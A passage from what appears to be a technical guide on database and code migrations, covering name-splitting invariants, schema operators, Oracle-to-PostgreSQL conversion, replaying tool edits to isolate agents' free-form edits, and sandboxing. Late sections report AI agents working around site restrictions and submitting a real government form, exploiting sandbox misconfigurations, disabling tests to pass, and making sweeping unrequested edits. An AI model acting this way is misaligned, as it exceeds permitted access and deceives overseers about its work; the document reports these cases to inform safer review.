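| Gabriel García Márquez | Gabriel García / Márquez | Gabriel / García Márquez |
| Mao Zedong | Mao / Zedong | Zedong / Mao |
| Sukarno | (empty) / Sukarno | none |

Mary Ann Evans and Gabriel García Márquez both have three words, so a rule that only counts words cannot divide both correctly into given and family names. A language model could divide these famous names, but it could not determine which word in "Wei Li" is the family name, because either can be and the customer may have typed them in either order. Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, had only one name, so there is no correct way to divide it.

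The move should preserve three invariants:

- **Record count:** the table has as many customers after the move as before.
- **Keys:** every customer number, the key that identifies a row, still appears exactly once and still matches that customer's orders.
- **No lost values:** every part of every old name is still stored somewhere.

A tool can check the first two exactly. For the third, it can join the two new columns and compare the result with `full_name`. This would catch a missing middle name, but it would accept the incorrect division "Gabriel García" and "Márquez". It would also reject the correct division of Mao Zedong, because joining the columns gives "Zedong Mao". Ignoring word order would fix this, but the check would still accept every wrong division in the table.

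### Fixed operators and Wikipedia's history

SQL's commands for changing a schema do little to move existing data into the new structure. Database researchers have therefore designed schema modification operators, which change the structure and the data together. In 2008, Curino, Moon and Zaniolo introduced PRISM, a system in which a developer describes a change as a list of these operators. PRISM then migrates the data and rewrites old queries to run on the new schema.

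In *Schema Evolution in Wikipedia*, Curino, Moon and colleagues used PRISM's operators to classify the changes to Wikipedia's database. Its schema went through 171 versions between April 2003 and November 2007, growing from 17 tables to 34 and from 100 columns to 242. About 55% of the steps between versions changed the tables' structure. Eleven kinds of operator, used 269 times in total, were enough to describe these changes. Adding, dropping and renaming columns made up 81% of the uses.

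The operators did not cover indexes, which speed up searches, although 40% of the steps changed indexes or keys. Ordinary SQL has commands for such changes, so this gap does not show that free-form edits were needed.

The operators covered effectively all structural changes, but some of the work was done in functions outside them. The operator that adds a column can fill it using any function the developer supplies. Curino and colleagues give currency conversion and address splitting as examples. Their counts do not separate columns filled by a function from those filled with a constant, so they do not show how often a developer had to write the difficult part.

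Programs that use the database also have to change. Only about 22% of the queries written for old versions of Wikipedia's schema stayed valid through all the later versions. The rest would have needed rewriting even if the data had been moved correctly, so PRISM both moves the data and rewrites the queries.

A later language, BiDEL, has ten operators. In *Living in Parallel Realities*, Herrmann, Voigt and colleagues (2016) used these operators 211 times to rebuild all 171 versions of Wikipedia's database schema exactly and to move data between versions. BiDEL leaves out constraints (rules such as "every order must have a customer") and functions stored in the database. The test also does not establish that the migrated values matched those produced by Wikipedia's own scripts.

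### What relational completeness promises

A set of operators that covers one project's history is not guaranteed to suffice for the next. Herrmann, Voigt and colleagues wanted such a guarantee for *CoDEL*, the language on which BiDEL builds, and based it on relational algebra, a small set of mathematical operations on tables, such as selecting rows, choosing columns and joining two tables. A language is *relationally complete* if it can turn a database into any other database whose tables relational algebra can compute from the original tables.

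Two operations are enough to meet this definition:

- Add(*R*, *e*) creates a table *R* from an expression *e* in relational algebra.
- Del(*R*) deletes the table *R*.

This pair would be awkward to use, but it serves as a standard for completeness. CoDEL is complete because its more convenient operators can reproduce every operation of the algebra. PRISM++, an extended version of PRISM, had passed tests on the histories of several open-source projects, but Herrmann and colleagues judge it incomplete because they found no intuitive way to make it remove from one table all the rows that also occur in another. The shop would need this operation to delete unsubscribed customers from a mailing list.

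In CoDEL, the shop could write its whole change in three lines:

```
ADD COLUMN given_name AS given(full_name) INTO customer
ADD COLUMN family_name AS family(full_name) INTO customer
DROP COLUMN full_name FROM customer
```

Completeness means that a developer never has to leave the language to rearrange the tables, but it does not help with writing `given` and `family`, the functions that split each name. *CoDEL* has a similar example, where the function `getZip` finds a postcode from a person's name, age and address. It returns 01187 for the address "Street 10", which requires information from outside the table.

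No function of `full_name` alone can split every name correctly into given and family names. Suppose two customers are both called Wei Li, but Li is the family name of one and the given name of the other. The function must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one. A more powerful language would not help, because the column doesn't record which part is the family name.

Completeness does not prevent data loss either. One CoDEL operator joins two tables and then deletes the originals. Unless the developer asks for an "outer" join, any row without a match in the other table is lost. Another operator merges two tables and removes duplicate rows. Both operators can break the record-count invariant even when they work as designed.

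### Hand-written steps in practice

Most programmers do not use these research languages. Web frameworks such as Rails and Django include migration tools with operations for common schema changes, and developers can add code for anything else. *Schema Evolution in Interactive Programming Systems* (2024) describes Rails migrations as comparable to SQL's schema commands and says they often need extra Ruby or SQL code. It also says that SQL databases have no general support for migrating data, so developers mostly write custom code for it.

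There seems to be no good published figure for how often fixed tools cannot make a database change. Django would be a convenient place to start counting, because its migration files label hand-written steps as `RunPython` or `RunSQL`. The count would still miss scripts that developers run outside the framework, and a step that fills in a constant would count the same as one that splits names.

### Moving from Oracle to PostgreSQL

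Better figures exist for moves between different makers' databases, though they measure code conversion rather than the copying of records. Oracle and PostgreSQL use different dialects of SQL, and many companies also store programs inside their Oracle databases. Ora2Pg is a widely used fixed tool for converting both the SQL and the stored programs.

Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, compared three ways of converting 1,448 pieces of Oracle code at the consultancy EPAM Systems:

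| Method | Passed the available checks | Installed or ran in PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Ora2Pg and other fixed rules | 14.2% | 6 pieces (0.4%) |
| Language model | 90.5% | 275 pieces (19.0%) |
| Fixed rules, then models for the rest | 91.9% | 284 pieces (19.6%) |

The 14.2% is the closest figure here to a fixed tool's coverage. The hybrid did slightly better than the model alone and made 6.9% fewer model calls, but each method ran only once, so the small differences may be due to chance. For most pieces, the checks covered only the text of the code, often because other objects it depended on were missing.

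Textual similarity to a reference translation can be a poor guide to whether converted code works. *Fine-tuned LLM-based Code Migration Framework* (2025) uses such similarity to compare tools on about 1,800 scripts, and ranks Ora2Pg below every language model it tested. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that returning the Oracle code unchanged scored 0.111 on its own similarity measure, compared with 0.143 for a language model's translation. A program that copied the PostgreSQL half of the most similar training example scored 0.222, more than any of the model-based systems.

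Running the code is a stricter test. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) reports that a system regenerated 623 of 1,006 files for PostgreSQL, but only 380 of those ran. Code that PostgreSQL accepts can still behave differently from the original. In a separate part of their study, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues checked accepted conversions against real Oracle output and found that 9 of 93 were wrong. After a round of fixes, PostgreSQL accepted 21 more conversions, but 25 of the 114 were now wrong, so only five more were correct than before.

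About four weeks of further work, with people judging the results, raised the number of conversions shown to be correct from 98 of 216 (45%) to 167 of 224 (75%). Much of that rise came from repairs to the testing system, so the increase does not measure how much the model's translations improved.

Oracle's `DATE` type stores both the date and the time of day, while PostgreSQL's `date` stores only the date. If a converter kept the type name, a data move could discard the time of every order while preserving all the rows and keys. The correct replacement is PostgreSQL's `timestamp`, and once someone has established that, a fixed rule can apply it everywhere.

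*RISE* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns a model's translations into rules of this kind. The researchers first tested direct translation on 143 PostgreSQL queries and stored procedures. GPT-4o, now an old model, got 76% right from a single prompt. Some of its errors were in parts of the query that needed no translation, such as when it changed a sum of sums into a single sum.

To avoid this, *RISE* works in four steps:

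1. A program cuts a long query down to a short one that still contains the incompatible feature.
2. The model translates the short query.
3. A program compares the two short queries and derives a rule.
4. The rule changes the original query and leaves the rest of it alone.

*RISE* translated 97 of the 99 queries and all 44 procedures correctly. Each derived rule is a small tool extension, which is slow to write by hand. Xie and colleagues count 1,900 lines of code for a single pair of databases in SQLGlot, a popular fixed translator. SQLGlot also made an error by keeping duplicate rows that the original query removed.

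A migration can also divide work between fixed tools and models by difficulty. The migration agent in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) scores each piece of Oracle code for complexity. Simple pieces go to Ora2Pg and exact rules, harder ones to a cheap model, and the hardest to a stronger model. If the parse of a piece is uncertain, the agent does not send it to the fixed converter. The agent's report lists what it could not verify, which is useful because a piece that passed every available check may have had very few checks.

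### Why a mistake is harder to undo

If an agent makes a bad edit to the shop's code, an engineer can restore the old text from the version history with one command. Most databases keep no comparable history of their values. If the shop drops `full_name` and later recreates it, the column will be empty. Joining the new columns to refill it would turn Mao Zedong into "Zedong Mao" and would not recover a middle name that the function had discarded.

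Developers sometimes reverse schema changes. In Wikipedia's schema history, 15 of the 170 steps returned to an earlier version. But a rollback that restores a dropped column does not by itself restore its data.

A backup helps, though less as time passes. If the shop notices the mistake after a week, restoring the whole database would erase a week of orders. Someone would instead have to copy the old names from the backup into the live table without overwriting any that customers had since corrected. The shop may also have sent the wrong names to a delivery company or printed them on letters.

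The shop could easily take a week to notice the error, because "Gabriel García" is valid text and no program crashes when it reads it. A wrong code edit often breaks a build or a test, but a wrong value usually goes unnoticed until a person sees it.

Free-form fallback is therefore riskier for data than for code. In the Java upgrades, an agent could try dozens of repairs without its failed attempts doing lasting harm. On a live database, a second attempt starts from data that the first may already have damaged. An agent that writes its own SQL can also change every customer's data by omitting the condition that limits a command to one customer. Fixed operators are safer because their effects are known in advance, but dropping a column with one is just as irreversible.

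### Copies, checks and staged writes

The shop can begin with a dry run, which calculates the new values without saving them. Suppose it has 100,000 customers, and the dry run finds 88,000 two-word names, 9,000 longer names and 3,000 one-word names. The last-word rule could fill both columns for 97% of customers, but it would split some of those names in the wrong place. The shop might use the rule only for two-word names and set the other 12,000 aside.

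The next step is to test the commands on a copy of the database that contains real data. On an empty copy, the shop could find out whether the commands run, but not how they affect the names it already has. Each attempt should also start with a fresh copy. Xie and colleagues reset the database before each comparison so changes made by one query could not affect the next result.

After the move, a reconciliation check compares the old data with the new. For the shop, it compares the record counts, the customer numbers and the words in each name. It should also count the customers whose new columns are still empty, because a migration that did nothing would leave the other three unchanged. Grynets, Babenko and colleagues ran into this problem when they scored an agent on whether its code behaved like the Oracle original. An empty script matched on 11 of 20 tests, because Oracle had raised no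 error on those 11, while the agent's code matched on one.

Only the customer or someone who knows about names can judge whether a name has been divided correctly. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen divisions and finds no mistakes, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the divisions are wrong, but that could still mean almost 880 errors among 88,000 names. A language model could check all of them, but its verdicts may be inconsistent. The model that Grynets, Babenko and colleagues used as a judge changed 16.2% of its verdicts when it was given the same input twice.

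Staged writes limit the damage from the errors that remain:

1. Add the new columns and keep `full_name`.
2. Change the shop's programs so that they save new names in both forms.
3. Fill the new columns in small batches, recording whether a rule, a model or the customer supplied each division.
4. Switch the programs to the new columns one at a time.
5. Drop `full_name` only when no program uses it and new errors have stopped appearing.

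Until the fifth step, the shop can correct a faulty rule and run it again on the original names. Because the shop records who or what divided each name, it can do this without overwriting customers' own corrections.

InVerDa, the system built around BiDEL, can generate the extra code needed to keep the old and new columns in agreement. In a task-list example, *Living in Parallel Realities* replaces 359 lines of hand-written SQL with three lines of BiDEL, and the generated code is at most about 4% slower. Programs can use either version of the schema, and a write to one appears in the other. InVerDa also keeps extra tables for information that an operator would otherwise discard. Herrmann and colleagues proved that data written through one version reads back unchanged, whichever version the database physically stores.

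This proof covers the copying between versions, but not the shop's own functions. If an old program saved "Gabriel García Márquez", InVerDa would use those functions to fill in the new columns, and the wrongly split name would appear there immediately.

The shop may not need to split the names. If it only wants to greet customers in emails, it could add an optional `preferred_name` column, leave `full_name` unchanged and ask customers to fill it in when they next log in. A fixed tool can make that schema change, and nobody has to guess how to split Wei Li's name.

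## Separating tool-made edits from free-form edits

Unlike most databases, code has a version history, so a reviewer can rerun the same tool operations on the original code and compare the result with what an agent submitted. Any difference is a free-form edit, and people can focus their checking on those edits.

### Record, replay and subtract

Suppose an online shop plans to display prices with tax. It asks a coding agent to rename the method `price`, which returns the price before tax, to `netPrice`. The agent runs a rename tool, which changes 2,000 lines in 310 Java files, and then edits 12 lines in three files itself. Seven of these lines are in an email template and four are in a report definition, where the old name appears as plain text. The last is in `Refund.java`, on a line that the tool had already changed. In total, the change covers 2,011 lines in 312 files.

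The shop can separate the two kinds of edit in five steps:

1. While the agent works, a program logs the starting version of the code and every tool operation in order, with the tool's version, arguments and options. Here the log has one entry, for the rename.
2. The program copies the starting version into a clean environment and runs the logged operations there.
3. It compares the replayed files with the submitted ones. Of the tool's 2,000 lines, 1,999 match. The 12 lines that the agent edited differ.
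4. It saves the replayed version as one commit and the 12 differences as a second commit on top.
5. The shop builds and tests the code after each commit. A person reviews the log entry and reads the 12 lines.

The log does not have to be trusted, because if it omits an operation or includes a false one, the replay will not match the submission and the remainder will grow. This protection depends on the replay program accepting only a fixed list of operations. Otherwise an agent could pass off all 12 lines as tool edits by using a command like IntelliJ IDEA's patch command or rules it wrote itself.

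Replaying is simplest when the agent runs the tool first. If the agent writes a new method by hand and then moves it with the tool, replaying the move on the original code will fail because the method does not exist there. The agent can avoid this by starting a new commit whenever it switches between tool operations and free-form edits. The program then replays each tool commit on the code from the commit just before it.

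The same comparison would have suited the test files that Slack's codemod annotated for a model to finish.

### An edit on a line the tool changed

In `Refund.java`, the shop refunds small orders automatically and sends larger ones to a manager. An ordinary comparison of the original and submitted code shows this change:

```diff
- if (order.price() < limit) {
+ if (order.netPrice() <= limit) {
```

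It appears among 1,999 other lines that replace `price` with `netPrice`, so a reviewer could easily miss the added `=`. Comparing the replay with the submission removes the rename from view:

```diff
- if (order.netPrice() < limit) {
+ if (order.netPrice() <= limit) {
```

Orders for exactly the limit no longer need a manager's approval. The program must compare the text of each line to find this change. If it hid every line the tool had touched, it would report 11 free-form lines and miss the one that affects refunds. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) uses the term "impure" for refactorings that share a location with other changes in this way.

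The replay also exposes edits that an ordinary comparison cannot show. If the agent changed one `netPrice` back to `price`, that line in the submission would match the original but differ from the replay.

### Bitcoin Core's scripted changes

Bitcoin Core, the main software for the Bitcoin network, has used a similar procedure since 2017. The author of a large, repetitive change puts a short script in the commit message. A program runs the script on the previous version of the code and checks that the result matches the submitted commit. Hand edits have to go in a separate commit.

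The developer furszy (2026) reports in *scripted-diff* that the project had 394 of these commits by May 2026, and that about 95% consisted of a few kinds of operation. Renames appeared in 73% of them. But the scripts can contain any command, so a malicious author could hide a harmful one in a script that reviewers run on their own computers. furszy proposes replacing the scripts with two fixed operations, one for replacing text and one for renaming files. Another developer objected that authors would still write scripts for more complex changes, and that reviewers might still run them.

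Scripts can also fail when run with a different tool version or on a different operating system. Sjors (2024), in *Historical scripted-diff failures (trivial)*, reran all 313 scripted commits made by then and found six that failed, none of them harmful. A newer version of a formatting tool likely caused one failure. Some other commits passed on Ubuntu Linux but not on a Mac. A replay therefore needs the original tool version and operating system, or it may report tool edits as free-form ones.

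The checking program also needs to be checked. In June 2026, maflcko (2026), in *lint*, proposed a repair because a script could pass even if one of its commands failed.

A saved script also helps when other people change the code during a long review. As a developer points out in *doc* (2019), rerunning the script on the newer code avoids merge conflicts and updates new uses of the old name, although someone still has to review the result.

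### Changes without a log

If a change arrives without a log, a detection program can try to identify the refactorings it contains. *RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021) cites tests in which RefactoringMiner found 94% of the refactorings present, and 99.6% of those it reported were real. RefDiff, tested on Go code, found 80%, and 92% of those it reported were real.

These figures count refactorings, so they do not show how many changed lines the refactorings explain. Someya, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring this in *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* They took 100 pairs of Java methods that behave identically, used RefactoringMiner to detect the refactorings in each pair, applied those to the first method, and measured how much it still differed from the second.

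The detected refactorings explained an average of 20% of the difference. This rose to 34% when the researchers matched the methods' names by hand and repeated the detection. They then added 67 operations of their own, such as swapping the two branches of an `if`, which raised the figure to 77.5%. The pairs came from a collection of methods that do the same job, not from successive versions of one method, so real refactorings are probably easier to explain. Even so, logging an operation when it happens is much more reliable than inferring it later.

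*Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (2024) describes an earlier review tool that read a log of refactorings and displayed only the remaining changes.

### Whether separation helps reviewers

Research has found that refactoring-aware review, which shows refactorings separately from other changes, gives reviewers less to read. Brito and Valente had eight professional developers use a browser add-on that labels detected refactorings for three months. With the add-on, the median number of lines to review fell from 14.5 to 2 for a moved function and from 113 to 55 for an extracted one. About 13% of the moves and extractions it reported were wrong. Brito and Valente did not test whether the developers reviewed faster or found more defects.

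Separating edits with a program can save people the time they spend sorting them by hand. In *On the Identification and Analysis of Refactoring-related Modifications*, Oliveira (2024) asked 11 developers to identify by hand which edits in a commit belonged to a given refactoring. This took a median of about four minutes per refactoring, and sometimes as long as 14. The developers then saw a program's answer, and in 77 of 96 cases they judged that it had found every related edit.

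The best test of review quality is a controlled experiment in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018). Twenty-eight developers and students reviewed a change of about 100 lines to a small Java game. The change combined a refactoring with a new feature and contained three planted defects. Half of the reviewers received the refactoring and the feature together, and the other half received them separately.

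| Result for each group of 14 | Mixed | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. The experiment gives no good evidence that separation makes reviewers faster or helps them find more defects, though 28 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Separation might help more when 12 edited lines are scattered among 2,000 renamed ones, but the experiment did not test a ratio that extreme.

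### Reviewing agents' changes

Coding agents often add refactorings that nobody requested, though people do so more often. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found them in 21% of 3,691 agent-written patches for Java bugs and feature requests, compared with 37% of human patches. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced.

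Tian and colleagues describe an agent that went much further. It was asked to remove three lines of unused code and changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. If an agent made such edits without a tool, they would all count as remainder, and a limit on the remainder's size could block the change before anyone read it.

Using a tool for the mechanical part also avoids some errors. In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) examined why refactorings written freely by language models failed their tests. Incorrect or inconsistent renaming caused 15.3% of the failures, and new functionality or variables caused 13.7%. A rename tool would probably prevent most of the renaming failures, and a reviewer could find the additions by comparing the refactoring with a replay of the tool's edits. These results also come from older models.

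Agents' changes often receive little human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 69.9% of 9,616 change requests from agents had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. When people do take part, the work can take longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

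Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers were approving out of habit, but cannot rule out that the agents' code had improved. Reducing 2,011 lines to 12 could make careful reading more realistic, though reviewers could also get used to approving short remainders.

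### Errors that the replay cannot reveal

A matching replay proves that the tool made an edit, but the edit may still be wrong. If IntelliJ IDEA moves an array access outside the `if` that protects it, a replay with the same version will repeat the mistake and match.

*Bugs in the Shadows* (2025) analyzes 518 bugs in the refactoring tools of Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans, and also reports 130 previously unknown bugs in the latest versions. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (2025) cites automated testing that found 106 bugs across 39 implementations of refactoring operations. That testing used generated programs to look for faults, so the count of 106 does not show how often a typical rename goes wrong.

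The tool's commit therefore needs its own build and tests. A build would catch most of the bugs that Gheyi and colleagues collected. For each of the others, there is a test that passes before the refactoring and fails afterwards, but a real project may not have such a test.

The tool can also correctly carry out a badly chosen operation. Suppose the shop's gift cards have a `price` method that returns a price with tax included. If the tool renames it to `netPrice` along with the others, a programmer who trusts the new name may add tax a second time. The reviewer should look at every method definition that the tool renamed, which is a much shorter list than the 2,000 changed lines.

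Missing edits are harder to notice. In the `InvoicePrinter` example, the settings file was the same in the replay and the submission, so the remainder would be empty even though the program crashed at start-up. A start-up test or a text search for the old name could find the problem.

Bitcoin Core's developers disagree about how much of a scripted change people read. furszy thinks reviewers rarely read all of it, but others in the same discussion insist they should, and one says he always does. Another recreates the change himself and sometimes compares the compiled programs, which a simple rename should leave unchanged. This comparison works for C++, where the compiled program need not contain method names, but compiled Java files do contain them, so renaming a method changes the files.

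The size of the remainder is a poor guide to its risk, as Google's two-line memory-ordering fixes show. In the shop's 12 lines, a mistake in the email template might leave a price blank, while the extra `=` changes who can receive money without approval. A reviewer needs to see the whole refund method and find out why the agent changed it. A test with an order exactly at the limit would show the difference between the two commits, and the shop could then remove the `=` without undoing the rename.

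## Choosing between a person, a sandboxed agent and a new operation

A reviewer can replay a tool's operations to see which edits an agent made freely, but a team can also decide in advance who or what should make such edits. The best choice depends mostly on how often a change recurs and how much harm a mistake could do before anyone notices it.

Suppose an online shop's programs display dates with the function `showDate(d)`, which always uses the head office's time zone. The shop has started to deliver abroad, so it wants every call to name a time zone, as in `showDate(d, zone)`. A codemod converts 2,000 calls where the nearby code makes the right zone clear, and leaves 300. The shop has four fallbacks for these:

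| Fallback | Cost | Delay | Assurance | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave and mark | Almost nothing now, a little with each later change | None | The old code behaves as before | The old code spreads or stops working |
| Person | About the same for every call | Until someone is free | Depends on the person's knowledge and attention | A tired or hurried mistake |
| Sandboxed agent | Some computing, plus review of every edit | Minutes, plus the wait for review | Whatever the tests and reviewers can detect | A plausible wrong edit passes |
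| New operation | High once, then very low | Until someone has written and tested it | The same rule applies everywhere | One mistake appears in every matching place |

### Leaving the old code in place

The shop could keep the old form of `showDate` and put a comment above each of the 300 calls. This takes almost no work but leaves the shop with two ways of displaying a date. Later changes have to cover both, as at Spotify, and someone writing a new page may copy the wrong one.

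Leaving the calls as they are can still be the right decision. At half an hour per call, a person would need 150 hours to convert all 300. If keeping both forms takes the shop two hours of work a month, the conversion would need just over six years to save that much time. A shop that plans to replace these programs next year has little reason to convert them, as long as it can tolerate the old dates until then.

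This calculation fails when the old code is about to stop working. Slack could not upgrade to React 18 and keep its Enzyme tests. Google, however, could leave many packages on x86 because it still had x86 machines to run them.

VirtusLab's *H.6 Migration*, a guide to large code changes, recommends measuring completion by how much of the old state is gone, not by how many patches have merged. It also recommends a safeguard against backsliding and a condition for the final cleanup. The shop could use an automatic check to reject new calls to the old form, since programmers could otherwise add them as fast as others remove them. A named person could then delete the old form once no calls to it remain.

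### When a new operation pays for itself

Writing a tool extension takes *F* hours once and *c* hours for each call it converts. The alternative, a person or an agent, takes *h* hours of human time per call. For *n* calls, the extension costs *F* + *cn* and the alternative costs *hn*, so the extension is cheaper when

*n* > *F* / (*h* − *c*).

If *h* is no larger than *c*, the extension never saves time. The following inputs are illustrative, not measured, and assume that each call to the extension needs 0.02 hours (about a minute) of checking.

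| Alternative to the extension | *h* | Threshold if *F* = 40 | Threshold if *F* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes the edit | 0.5 | about 83 calls | about 8 calls |
| An agent makes the edit and a person reviews it | 0.1 | 500 calls | 50 calls |

If there are 300 similar calls and the extension takes 40 hours to write, the shop would spend a total of 46 hours on the extension, 150 on manual edits or 30 on reviewing an agent's edits. If an AI system cuts the time to write the extension to four hours, that option takes ten hours in total, the least time of the three.

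Only calls that the extension can convert count towards *n*. If its rule fits half of the 300 calls, the shop should compare 150 with the threshold and find another fallback for the rest.

Wright reports a 500-edit rule of thumb at Google. It matches the 500 in the table only by chance, because Google's rule compares using its change tools with editing by hand, whereas the table's figure is based on reviewing an agent's edits. If learning and running Google's tools took an eight-hour day, a threshold of 500 edits would imply about a minute of manual work per edit.

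An edit count also leaves out the work of getting approvals. Sourcegraph's *Large-scale code changes* reports that Chromium, the open-source browser project, counts directories instead, and its large-scale change process applies once a change touches roughly ten that have their own listed owners.

AI has probably reduced *F* already, though mostly by making rules faster to write. In tests by Allain and colleagues, GPT-5.4 needed only a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text) to write the rules for one change, and between 68% and 100% of its results ran, depending on the rule language and the kind of change. But on two sets of bugs with test suites, when a rule's output differed from the human fix, it passed the tests at most 18% of the time. So most of a four-hour *F* would go on testing and correcting the rule. Allain and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved and dividing complex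 changes into smaller rules. They also found that examples do not always show how general a rule should be, so its author may have to state that.

Better agents can raise the threshold by reducing *h*. If the shop needed only 0.03 hours to review each of the agent's edits, the threshold for a four-hour extension would rise from 50 calls to 400. But because *h* is human time, a team can also reduce it by reading less carefully, so the model has to include the errors that reviewers then miss.

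Let *L* be the cost of an error that nobody catches before release, *p* the chance of one in an agent's edit, and *q* the chance of one in the extension's edit. The condition becomes

*n* > *F* / (*h* − *c* + (*p* − *q*)*L*).

Suppose such an error takes ten hours to find and repair, and occurs in 1% of the agent's edits and 0.1% of the extension's. The threshold for a 40-hour extension then falls from 500 calls to about 235, so the extension would save time over the shop's 300 calls. If the error rates were reversed, the extension would take more time per call than the agent, and building it would never save time.

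An average error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. An agent with a 1% error rate would probably get about three of the 300 calls wrong, in unrelated places. A rule with the same average error rate might have a 1% chance of getting all 300 wrong. Someone would probably notice 300 wrong dates quickly and repair the rule, while three scattered errors could remain for years. But if the calls sent payments, 300 mistakes at once could be much worse than three.

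### How well people check the work

A person can ask the delivery team which time zone a page should use, which may not be clear from the code. But the shop needs people's time both for the calls it escalates and for reviewing an agent's edits, and Spotify has already found that review is its bottleneck.

Human review can decline when the number of code changes grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 change requests at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many change requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of change requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell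 from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three change requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully and found nothing to say. The share of changes that the company later reverted also did not rise. But He and colleagues point out that many defects never lead to a revert, and they found that the company kept pace by sending work around human reviewers, not by reviewing faster. A team that plans to escalate the changes its tools cannot make should therefore not assume that each case will get the same attention as the number of cases grows.

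Escalation also takes time. At the same company, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster than people's on average, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. It suggests that the fastest agent, Codex, may receive simpler tasks. The slower result is probably the better guide to a remainder, because those are the cases a tool has already failed to handle.

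*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggests that projects decide what to review by how risky a change seems. Projects that sometimes merge without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes, but for only 8% to 14% of each kind of human change. Skipping review of agents' changes to tests seems unwise, because agents in the Java upgrades sometimes passed by disabling tests, and a weakened test makes every later change harder to trust.

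Giving part of the review to another model has not clearly solved the problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received reviews written by a language model found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and did not save time. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that 45% of agents' changes were merged when only AI reviewers had reviewed them, compared with 68% when only people had. The merge rates are weaker evidence about review quality, because projects may leave unwanted changes to the AI reviewers.

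### What an escalation should contain

There is little direct evidence on what a person needs to decide an escalated case well. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that studies of agents' change requests record what reviewers did but reveal little about how much evidence individual reviewers need.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In its example, an agent links a change to the wrong issue, a developer accepts the convincing description, and the system then chooses reviewers with the wrong expertise. The argument is based on a proposed design, not a measured result, but it is a good reason to show people the evidence before any recommendation.

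For one of the shop's calls, an escalation could contain:

- the line of code and what it is for, here the delivery estimate in a confirmation email
- the reason the codemod stopped, which is that the code nearby contains both the customer's time zone and the warehouse's
- the question to answer and who is likely to know
- the effect of each answer on a real order, such as "3 May" or "4 May"
- the tests that ran, and the fact that none of them compares time zones
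- what happens if nobody replies, which is that the old call stays and keeps its comment

The example order probably matters most, because it lets someone on the delivery team judge which date is right without reading code. The shop should also combine calls that raise the same question, since asking it 40 times would encourage people to answer without thinking.

### What a sandbox limits

The shop's sandbox would have three kinds of limit:

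- **Files:** the agent can change a copy of the code, but not the original or anything else on the machine.
- **Network:** the agent cannot reach the live website, the email system or the wider internet, except for any addresses that the shop has approved.
- **Credentials:** the agent has no passwords or keys for the customer database, and cannot merge its own edits.

These limits protect the shop only if someone sets them correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of records from the company's recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

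Instructions are a weaker limit than a sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. A sandbox with no connection to the real site would have prevented that submission.

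Anthropic reports that these cases had minimal real-world impact, and the cases do not show how often agents behave this way. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour.

Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, as Search Engine Journal also reports. The changes left over after a fixed tool has run are likely to include an unusually large share of such tasks. When the shop's codemod cannot determine the time zone, it leaves the call alone, but an agent told to convert all 300 calls may guess. The shop should therefore tell the agent that it may leave a call marked and unconverted, and should not score it only on the number of calls it converts.

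Even a perfect sandbox does not show that an edit is correct. Suppose the agent calculates the delivery estimate in the warehouse's time zone instead of the customer's. The shop's tests pass because they use a customer in the same zone as the warehouse. The agent has stayed within every limit, but customers abroad will see wrong dates once the shop accepts the edit. The code will then run on the live website with the shop's real credentials, without the sandbox's protection.

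### Sorting the remainder

The shop does not have to treat all 300 calls the same way. It can sort them in this order:

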